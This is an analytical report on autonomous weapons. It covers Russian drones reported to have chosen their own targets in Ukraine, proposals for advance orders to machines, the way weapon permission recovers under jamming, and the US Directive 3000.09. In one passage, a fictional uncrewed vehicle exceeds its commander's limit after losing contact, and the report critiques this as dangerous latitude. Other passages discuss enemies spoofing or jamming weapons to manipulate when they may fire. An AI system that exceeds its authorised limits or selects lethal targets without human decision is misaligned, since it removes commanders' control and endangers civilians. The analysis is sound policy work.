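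A second case occurred on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on accounts from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators had sent the drone towards a particular location and that its software chose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code.

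Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the drone had no connection to its original operator and chose its targets alone. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone was trying to reach a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and that the debris killed three people. The software may have selected the petrol station or something near it, but probably did not select the victims.

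Recognition code also shows only that a drone has a capability, which it may not have used on a given flight. Earlier Molniyas carried vision software too, but an operator had to mark the target. Outsiders would need to see whether the new code can start an attack without an operator doing so. Still, this is better evidence than the UN panel offered about the Kargu-2 in Libya, because investigators in this case had the wreck and its software and examined the remains of several other drones.

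Four days after the New York Times published its findings, the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported that deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov had said Russia was expanding its use of FPV drones that find and strike targets themselves. Russian officials may exaggerate, but Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Zelenskyy, had less reason to overstate Russia's capabilities. According to Skubey (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet RT, Beskrestnov believes that V2U and the new Molniya are autonomous, that Russian software can recognise soldiers by their weapons, and that Ukraine does not yet use this technology on a large scale.

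### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

*Defining Autonomy* seems to give two answers on whether fully autonomous weapons have been fielded. It says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the drone itself, but also that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

Both statements can be true if they refer to different standards. Under the stricter one, people give the drone only a goal, and the drone plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies a target, and chooses how to strike it. Under the other, which the paper takes from US policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. A V2U that flies a mission planned by people could meet only the second standard. CSIS does not explain the apparent contradiction this way, but this reading fits its description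 of V2U as the closest anyone has come to end-to-end autonomy.

The second standard is the relevant one for authority over an attack, because a weapon can select its target without planning its own route. The table compares the arrangements by that standard.

| | Terminal guidance | Air base fallback | V2U without a modem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the area | Commander and pilot | Planners | Planners |
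| Who selects the target | Pilot | People, by the SBU's account | Software, by Ukrainian accounts |
| Who steers at the end | Software | Software | Software |
| Last human decision | Lock-on, or loss of the link | Loss of the link, at the latest | Launch |

By this standard, Russia has probably fielded drones that choose their own targets. CSIS's April 2026 report says Russia has "likely" done so, and the evidence supports that wording better than the unqualified statement in July. Euromaidan Press reached the opposite conclusion after interviewing more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, who had not seen navigation, detection, selection and attack combined in one weapon. But one of them, a Ukrainian drone developer known as Walrus, said both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. In November 2026, AIN, a Ukrainian technology outlet, repeated Ukrainian intelligence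 reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets.

The CAPTOR mine and Harpy were given this kind of authority decades earlier, but they targeted submarines and military radars, which are easier to distinguish from civilian objects than the vehicles and people V2U reportedly searches for, sometimes in towns.

### A longer reach for human choice, or a way to remove it

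Supporters can argue that terminal guidance only carries out a choice a person has already made. The pilot saw a particular truck and marked it, usually less than a minute before impact. Without terminal guidance, a drone that loses contact may miss the truck and hit something else with a live warhead. On this view, the pilot's decision is far more specific and more recent than a commander's decision to launch a Harpy.

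Critics can point to the five-step road map that The Fourth Law, a drone company, described to CSIS. It starts with terminal guidance, and a later step lets neural networks identify targets. Eventually, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and choose a point on the map. The reasons for the first step also apply to the later ones. A stronger jammer forces an earlier lock-on, and at some distance the pilot can no longer see what to mark. Walrus also notes that one operator could then direct attacks on several targets at once, which appeals to an army short of soldiers.

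The development of Russia's Molniya drone supports the critics. CSIS's April 2026 report describes a version that attacks targets an operator has marked. By July, if the Ukrainian investigators are right, Russia was using a version that selected targets without an operator. Terminal guidance had already put a camera, a computer and steering software on a cheap drone, so the remaining change was small, though not inevitable.

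Ukraine is the main evidence that letting drones complete attacks alone need not lead to letting them choose targets. It faces similar jamming and a worse shortage of soldiers, yet its forces have mostly left the choice of target to people. This is partly for practical reasons. Developers worry about friendly fire, and Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, considers full autonomy technically possible but hardly desirable for the military. Such reasons are a weak barrier, however, because they matter less as the software improves. An army can also resist jamming by controlling drones through optical fibre, which keeps a pilot in control with some loss of range and explosive power.

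UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the issue as a balance between ethics and a country's survival. The need to survive may justify accepting some risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. The Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). To decide between these views, researchers would need to know how often pilots and software attack the wrong object, which CSIS's hit rates do not show.

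The supporters' argument is sound if the drone may follow only the object its pilot marked. It fails if the drone may look for a similar object after losing the first, because the pilot has then chosen only a type of target. US policy makes a similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact. A software update could allow a drone to search for similar objects without changing what the pilot sees on the screen.

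## Orders set before launch and permission that can be withdrawn

When a drone loses its radio link, what it may still do depends on instructions people gave it earlier. For most of the weapons described so far, these instructions are short, such as a search area, a list of targets and a rule for lost link. Several recent proposals would expand them into much fuller orders for a mission nobody can supervise. Another proposal covers what the weapon may do as jamming comes and goes during the flight.

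### A directive modelled on medicine

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems. This would be similar to an advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. It would apply when people cannot usefully supervise a machine because it acts too fast, too little happens for anyone to stay alert, or there are too many machines to watch.

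The planning takes place largely in simulation, where planners can change the speed of events. They can slow down a defence against a cyber attack until people can consider each step, or speed up a long undersea patrol so that the decisions come at a human pace. The commander works through the scenarios with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators, then signs a directive that covers:

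- what the machine can do, and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is suitable for
- the missions and actions the commander authorises
- the commander's goals and how much risk they accept
- who is responsible for the manufacturer's design and who for the behaviour the commander authorised
- what the machine must record for later review.

One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a torpedo sent to disable a ship. Its directive might permit an attack on one class of warship in a particular strait until midnight, but forbid the attack if another vessel is within 500 metres.

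A directive also has to cover what the machine will not do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat should help, even if doing so reveals its position. A commander who never considers the question has still decided against helping, because the vessel will sail on.

Devitt acknowledges much evidence that advance care directives, the model taken from medicine, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and discussing every combination of illness and treatment beforehand is very hard. Devitt replies that planners can limit a machine to a few functions they can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

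This is less reassuring than it sounds because a doctor who reads a directive can see that the patient had a different situation in mind and ask the family, but nobody is there to do this for an unsupervised weapon. Another difference is that the commander is deciding about other people's lives, not their own body. Devitt replies to a similar objection that commanders still risk legal responsibility and psychological harm if a weapon they authorised does something terrible. Those risks give commanders a reason to plan carefully, but they may still not foresee what the weapon will encounter.

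Devitt takes one useful test from medicine. A patient's directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options. Similarly, a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot bear full moral responsibility for what they signed. Devitt argues that a justified weapon needs a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

### Giving a machine an aim

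Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase for a different idea. They argue that "meaningful human control", which they understand as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, wastes the benefits of autonomy and may be impossible when an enemy jams the link. They would replace it with mission command, which many Western armies use to manage human subordinates. The commander explains the mission's purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to carry out the mission.

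Devitt's commander authorises particular actions for foreseen conditions. Hepworth and colleagues would let the machine use some initiative in pursuing an aim, and even divide the mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. They illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital:

1. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses one with partial cover and tells it to put concealment ahead of speed.
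2. The commander sets a limit. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must report this and recommend what to do.
3. The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3%, which is within the limit.
4. A fallen tree blocks the track. A detour would add 7%, so the vehicle asks for guidance.
5. The message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour at once.
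6. Partway round, the commander receives the news and approves the detour.

Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and they are right for an ambulance, because waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier, while the detour carried only a modest risk. But the vehicle gained freedom to act when it lost contact, and the commander gave approval after it had exceeded the limit.

The same latitude would be dangerous in an armed drone. Suppose a missile launcher drives 300 metres beyond the drone's search area, and nobody answers the drone's request to follow. The drone's software could correctly infer that the commander wants the launcher destroyed and still be wrong to cross the boundary, which planners may have drawn to protect a hospital. Hepworth and colleagues themselves list mutual trust as a principle of mission command that does not apply to machines, and initiative as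 one that applies only in some contexts.

### What a commander must settle beforehand

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, focuses on the organisation around the weapon. Deveraux argues that US policy explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved and developed, but does not explain clearly enough what a commander must do before using one. The monograph proposes four supports, or "pillars".

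| Pillar | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Planners and operators train on these weapons and qualify formally | A course with academic tests and simulated missions |
| Authority | Written rules state who may release each weapon | Division level for weapons sent deep into enemy territory, brigade or battalion for less controversial ones |
| Restrictions | Staff complete a checklist for each mission | Flight paths, attack area, types of target, and the longest time without human contact |
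| Accountability | Units report and investigate mistakes | A shared database of mishaps, like the one for aviation safety |

Deveraux would count certified staff's planning of a lawful attack as the "appropriate" human judgement that US policy requires. He prefers restrictions written for each mission to sweeping ones. Allowing attacks only on distinctive targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, would answer the most pressing international concerns but make the weapons less useful.

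Deveraux tests the framework on imaginary missions. In one, loitering munitions form an aerial minefield over an enemy supply road. They may attack if they detect a bulk fuel vehicle or at least three vehicles together. Operators can switch them off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass, which they can't do with buried mines. But an aid convoy may also have three vehicles, so the rule is safe only if the commander has good evidence that civilians will not use the road at that time.

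In another mission, a swarm protects soldiers from enemy drones while an operator supervises it on a tablet. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander may let the operator join the fight and leave the swarm to continue unsupervised. Supervision would then end when the situation was most confused, though many of its targets would be other drones.

Accountability is the pillar most likely to fail in practice. Deveraux admits that some strikes could happen without anyone knowing, so nobody could investigate any mistakes in them. The records Devitt wants would help only if the weapon transmitted them or returned, because a munition that hits its target destroys its recorder.

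Like James Baker, Deveraux holds that a human is always in the loop. The monograph proposes defining the loop so that no weapon can count as outside human control, but a standard that every weapon meets by definition cannot be used to identify a badly controlled one. The four pillars are more useful because a unit can fail to meet them, for example by letting untrained staff plan the mission.

### Permission that shrinks in flight

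None of these proposals specifies in detail what should happen when conditions worsen after launch and then partly recover. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed this problem in an August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. He focuses on a weapon's permission state, which he distinguishes from legal authority because only people can hold legal authority.

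In his example, a loitering munition is operating within limits that a commander has approved. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys degrade its sensor data. The software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the munition receives one clean position update, or the link briefly returns. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that one improvement may restore full permission.

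Oktenli proposes that permission should shrink immediately when a required condition fails, but return slowly. Before restoring it, the software would need good evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.

One clean signal is weak evidence because jamming is rarely perfectly steady. Suppose the software checks its navigation every five seconds, and one check in five looks clean by chance during jamming. The chance that at least one of the 12 checks in a minute looks clean is

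1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 93%.

A weapon that needed only one clean check would probably regain permission while the jamming continued. If it needed six in a row, the chance of regaining permission in that minute would be less than 1 in 2,000.

This assumes that clean checks occur independently. An enemy who can fake a convincing satellite signal may be able to fake it for half a minute, so waiting gives less protection against deception than against noise. Checking the position against a different kind of sensor helps more. For example, a camera that matches the ground below to a stored map can expose a false satellite position. But the sources must be independent, and the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 may not have been.

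### Permission flapping

If the evidence hovers around a threshold, the weapon may repeatedly gain and lose permission to attack. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". Engineers prevent similar behaviour in other machines by using different thresholds for switching on and off, which is called hysteresis. A refrigerator may start cooling at 5°C and stop at 3°C. If both thresholds were 4°C, its motor would start and stop constantly.

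In this invented example, a munition's software scores the quality of satellite navigation from 0 to 100. The one-threshold version may attack whenever the score is at least 60. The two-threshold version loses permission to attack when the score falls below 60, and regains it only after the score has stayed at 80 or more for 30 seconds. An enemy jams the signal in bursts, and each score lasts until the next row.

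| Time (seconds) | Jamming | Score | One threshold | Two thresholds and a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 90 | May attack | May attack |
| 10 | Strong | 40 | No attack | No attack |
| 20 | Weak | 65 | May attack | No attack, score too low |
| 25 | Strong | 35 | No attack | No attack |
| 35 | None | 85 | May attack | No attack, wait begins |
| 45 | Strong | 50 | No attack | No attack, wait cancelled |
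| 55 | None | 85 | May attack | No attack, wait begins again |
| 85 | None | 90 | May attack | May attack |

The one-threshold version gains or loses permission to attack six times in 45 seconds. It is allowed to attack for five seconds and then for another ten in the middle of a jamming campaign. The two-threshold version loses permission once and regains it once, 30 seconds after the last burst of jamming.

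The gaps give the enemy some control over when the weapon may fire. A jammer crew could pause when the munition had a decoy in view, then resume when a real launcher had to move. Oktenli adds that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

The wait in the two-threshold version also lets a radar that transmits from second 60 to second 80 escape, although the jamming has stopped. Oktenli therefore proposes no universal number. He expects a short-range defence facing a mass attack to need a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians. A 30-second wait would effectively switch off the defence of a ship whose crew has seven seconds to approve a shot at a fast missile.

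### The four parts of a recovery rule

Oktenli would start by having designers list the evidence required before the weapon may take each action: navigating, transmitting, tracking an object, proposing a target, recommending an attack or carrying one out. The list might require evidence that the sensors work, the data is fresh, the weapon is inside the approved area and an operator is in contact with it. Lawyers and commanders could then examine the list before the weapon enters service. For a camera-guided munition in consent mode, part of the list might look like this.

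| Action | Evidence required | Satellite navigation fails | Radio link fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to a holding area | One working means of navigation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Track an object | Clear camera picture | Allowed | Allowed |
| Propose a target | Clear picture and working link | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Attack | Fresh identification, confirmed position and an operator's approval | Not allowed | Not allowed |

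The next part treats losing permission separately from regaining it, as the two-threshold version does. In Oktenli's example, one clean image should not cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted data.

He would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, position, software version or rules changed before the weapon fired, the permission would lapse. Under this rule, a Ukrainian drone could not use the old approval if its lock might have slipped from a marked truck to a bus.

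This part is too strict if taken literally. Oktenli includes a change of "sensor frame". For a camera, a frame is a single image, and a camera may take 30 a second. Designers would have to decide which changes matter.

The choice of required conditions matters even more. If an attack requires a working link, a Ukrainian drone that is jammed 250 metres from its target has to break off, which defeats the purpose of terminal guidance. If it requires only an unbroken track of the object the pilot marked, the drone can finish the attack. Oktenli's rule allows either condition, so it does not determine how much authority a weapon should have without a link.

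The last part is to have testers attack the recovery rule itself.

### Testing under jamming

US test requirements already cover many of the conditions that worry Oktenli. A Department of Defense (DoD) manual for operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024), took effect on 9 December 2024. According to Oktenli, it directs testers to include advanced electronic attack and inputs designed to mislead the software, and to explore failed and degraded states throughout a system's life.

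DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place while the design is easier to change. Its methods include continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the software as it runs and restricts it if it leaves safe limits. The guidebook also supports certifying systems task by task, which suits a weapon that may be fit to navigate under jamming but not to attack.

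Oktenli thinks testing lacks an explicit, standard requirement to measure the permission state over time. Testers would plot what the weapon was allowed to do during an electronic attack. They would check whether permission shrank when it should, returned too early, or switched back and forth under pulses of jamming, and whether old evidence could still justify an attack after a software update.

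Testers could use repeated trials to estimate an upper limit on how often a weapon regains permission too early. If this never happened in 300 independent trials, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. But the estimate would apply only to the kinds of jamming they had tried, and an enemy will look for others.

### Could an enemy jam its way to safety?

An enemy who knows that jamming removes permission to attack has a reason to jam continuously and create a safe zone. Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jamming, and the weapon would be free to act on the same poor information.

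He proposes instead that planners decide beforehand what a weapon may still do in degraded conditions. It might keep navigating, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area, and lose only the permissions that depended on evidence it could no longer rely on. It could still be allowed to attack some types of target if several onboard sensors agreed, but would need fresh confirmation from outside before attacking others.

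This is a good argument against letting the weapon attack regardless, but it does not remove the safe zone, because a drone that follows a launcher without attacking it does not stop the launcher from firing.

A waiting time can let the enemy create the safe zone with less jamming. If the two-threshold version needs 30 seconds without interference to regain permission, the enemy can jam for one second, pause for 29 and repeat. The weapon never regains permission, although the jammer transmits only about 3% of the time. The same bursts would stop the one-threshold version for only about one second in every 30.

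Designers can reduce this problem by providing another way to regain permission, such as a position fix from a camera or confirmation from an operator over a link that still works. Without one, the commander has to choose between a weapon that may attack too early and one that an enemy can easily keep from attacking. The better choice depends on the mission. Failing to attack a truck may matter little, while failing to attack a radar that is guiding missiles towards friendly aircraft may lead to several deaths.

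### Judgement before an attack or during it

Permission that shrinks in response to sensor readings cannot respond to what the sensors do not measure. For example, a navigation score stays the same when a child sits down beside the target. A deeper objection to advance orders is that nobody can foresee the scene in which a weapon will carry them out.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience for keeping people in lethal decisions. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong place, and two Rangers were hurt; one nearly lost his sight.

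Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he would not let it make the decision. Soldiers in close combat have to judge what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell the difference. In his view, software only compares what it detects with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

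Ramos's own case is awkward evidence for human judgement, because he was an experienced officer with good support and still misjudged the scene. Heller (2023) objects that critiques of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Ramos does not idealise himself in this way. But his case supports the argument for human responsibility better than the argument for human accuracy, since he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his.

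Oktenli's requirement for several sources might not have prevented the attack, because the intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all agreed.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose varying autonomy by function and mission phase. They would give software more freedom to collect and sort intelligence, but require immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing and attacking targets. They accept that this takes longer, but argue that the delay lets people judge more accurately. Their rule amounts to consent mode for every attack, which would prohibit automatic fire against a fast anti-ship missile and any attack by a drone that chooses its target without a link to an operator.

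Wood (2026) gives the fullest defence of advance orders. He argues that people can control a weapon without supervising it during the attack, because control depends on the "policy loop", in which they set the rules, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who understands this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. The commander can also require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that the weapon must not attack.

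Each limit rules out some of the things the weapon could hit, so that what remains is closer to what the commander wants. Wood calls a weapon limited in this way "will-extending". He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, such as software that recommends targets to people who have come to trust it more than themselves and may approve every strike without really deciding on any. A commander who sets careful limits on an unsupervised weapon could therefore have more control than an operator who approves whatever the software recommends.

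The experiments on automation bias support Wood's doubts about the operator, but they provide no evidence that commanders are good at foreseeing what an unsupervised weapon will encounter.

Wood's claim assumes that commanders act in good faith and understand the weapon, and it excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field. He argues only that lack of control is not a decisive objection to autonomous weapons, not that armies should use them. He would say the commander was in control even if the anti-tank weapon destroyed a bulldozer, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade even if a civilian is inside. The comparison weakens when a search lasts for hours, because the commander's information gets older. Wood accepts that longer delays require more precautions.

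Wood and Ramos are partly answering different questions. Wood wants someone to have understood and chosen the risk, so that they can answer for the result, while Ramos wants someone to consider the particular person the weapon would attack. A careful advance order can meet Wood's condition without meeting Ramos's.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides the responsibility among designers, commanders and operators. It suggests that limits a commander sets in advance can matter more than a last-minute intervention, since operators may be tired, overloaded or too slow. But it concedes that no testing can predict every outcome, particularly against an enemy who adapts. That is a reason to keep a working veto wherever the communications link and the time allow one, even if the advance limits provide most of the control.

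Limits set in advance are weakest when the target is a person, who may surrender after launch. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on its law and policy blog, renews the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Deveraux mentions a similar restriction as an option for US policy.

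## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The US military has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest public edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and is usually known by its number, Directive 3000.09. It is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without congressional approval. It covers the design of weapons and their use in combat, and names the officials who must approve the most autonomous ones.

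The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It would therefore not cover the CAPTOR mine, which could choose a submarine and attack it with nobody watching.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Class | Who selects the target | What an operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
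| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies; sometimes nothing, as with a "fire and forget" missile |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Other autonomous weapons | The weapon | Varies; sometimes nothing |

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This definition includes supervised weapons, so the Pentagon's term is broader than full autonomy. The 2012 edition referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The 2023 edition dropped the word "human", which makes little difference because it defines an operator as a person.

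A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and track objects, suggest targets, time its shot and steer itself to impact, but an operator must select each target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group. A Harpy sent to attack any radar of a certain type is therefore autonomous, while the CBU-105 is semi-autonomous.

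The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select targets alone, but as semi-autonomous if the military *intends* it to attack only what an operator has selected, so some weapons fit both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril markets them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must decide whether to attack each potential target.

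The directive's definition of a supervised weapon is weaker than the veto-window test. It requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but sets no minimum time for them to intervene. Suppose a gun fires at a friendly drone two seconds after its first warning. The operator cannot save that drone but may stop the gun before it shoots down the next one. The gun would still meet the definition if the Pentagon considered the loss of one drone acceptable.

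### Human judgement, but not always during the attack

Designers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some US officers have taken this to mean that a person must approve every attack. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". That article concerned the 2012 edition, but the 2023 edition does not require a person to approve every attack either. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

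The word "appropriate" lets both the amount of judgement and its timing vary. A commander may exercise that judgement hours before an attack by choosing the type of target, the area and the time, and Roorda and Wood defend this kind of control. Just Security notes that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible. One fixed rule could hardly suit both a ship with seconds to respond and a drone searching for trucks. But the directive does not define "appropriate", so it is hard to show that any particular weapon fails to meet the standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

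The directive requires controls that let a trained operator tell which actions the weapon will perform and which need a person, what state the system is in, and how to switch functions on and off. If the Patriot equipment used in 2003 had met this standard, the tactical director should have been able to tell that readying the launchers would also let them fire.

### When a weapon must stop or ask

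A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose a munition may hunt missile launchers inside a 50 km² area until 2 p.m. At 1:58 it is chasing a launcher that is about to cross the boundary. It has to break off unless an operator extends the limit, which is impossible if the radio link has failed. This allows less initiative than Hepworth and colleagues would give a machine that cannot reach its commander.

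The rule is only as strict as the limits that people set. A commander could allow nine hours and a whole province.

The 2012 edition had a separate clause requiring designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would attack only targets an operator had already selected if it lost contact. The 2023 edition has no separate clause, but its definitions lead to a similar result. A drone designed to choose a new target after losing contact no longer attacks only what an operator selected, so it is an autonomous weapon and normally needs senior approval. A drone that finishes its attack on a truck the operator had already marked, as many Ukrainian drones do, remains semi-autonomous.

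The 2023 edition also lists jamming, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. "Minimising" means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, so the requirement does not rule out firing when the communications link is down.

### Who must approve the weapon

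Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon both before formal development and before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement and that lawyers have reviewed it.

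This senior review is not necessary for:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against very fast or very large attacks
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

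The exemptions for supervised defences cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Aegis and Phalanx qualify when they defend a ship against missiles. The directive does not require the equipment to be unoccupied, so the exemptions may also cover fire at crewed aircraft, like those the *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* fired on by mistake.

Commanders need the same senior approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. This limits mode authority. For example, an officer who may switch a base's gun to automatic against drones would need that approval before letting it fire automatically at soldiers.

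An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Testers must also identify any new operating states that a software change creates. If the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, they may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system. These requirements are close to what Oktenli wants, but the directive does not specifically require testers to track permission to attack during jamming.

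The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A legislative provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, would require the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

Outsiders know little about how the review process works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The directive permits offensive, fully autonomous weapons if the officials approve them, and the department does not disclose those decisions. The text therefore does not support Just Security's inference that the US military does not currently authorise such weapons.

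A congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Those guidelines cover much more than the senior review, so the finding does not show that any weapon went without that review.

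### Three imagined weapons

Applying these rules to some invented weapons shows how small changes can alter the answer.

| Weapon | Class | Senior review? | Change that would alter the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone follows a truck its pilot has marked, and can hit it without a link | Semi-autonomous | No | The drone may look for a similar truck if it loses the first |
| A gun at a staffed base shoots down incoming drones while a soldier watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | The gun may also fire at people near the fence |
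| A munition with no link spends two hours searching 50 km² for any launcher of one model | Autonomous | Yes, at both stages | An operator selects one particular launcher before launch |

With a radio link and a stop button, the launcher-hunting munition would be operator-supervised, but it would still need senior review because it is not defending anything. The gun is exempt even if the soldier has barely enough time to react. Whether a supervised weapon needs review therefore depends more on its purpose and targets than on how well the supervisor can intervene.

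### Which edition is in force

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 90 days, or 3 September, and required a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, so the 2023 edition remains the latest public text. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it.

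NSPM-11 gives some idea of what the new edition should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. This does not necessarily require that people be able to veto an attack. An air force could arguably meet the definition by correcting its software after a mistaken strike.

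The memorandum also requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. To keep suppliers out of that chain, it directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. A few months earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. A supplier's safeguards can limit what a weapon's software may do, even though the supplier has no military authority over the attack.

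Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks. In a letter dated 12 June, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Allies might then restrict American use of their bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong target.

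### The Senate's draft law

If Congress put parts of the directive into law, the Pentagon could not remove them by itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Senator Mark Kelly, who had proposed one of the rules, voted against the bill, partly because of its cost.

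The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It also makes the requirement more concrete. As the Arms Control Association summarises it, weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
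- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

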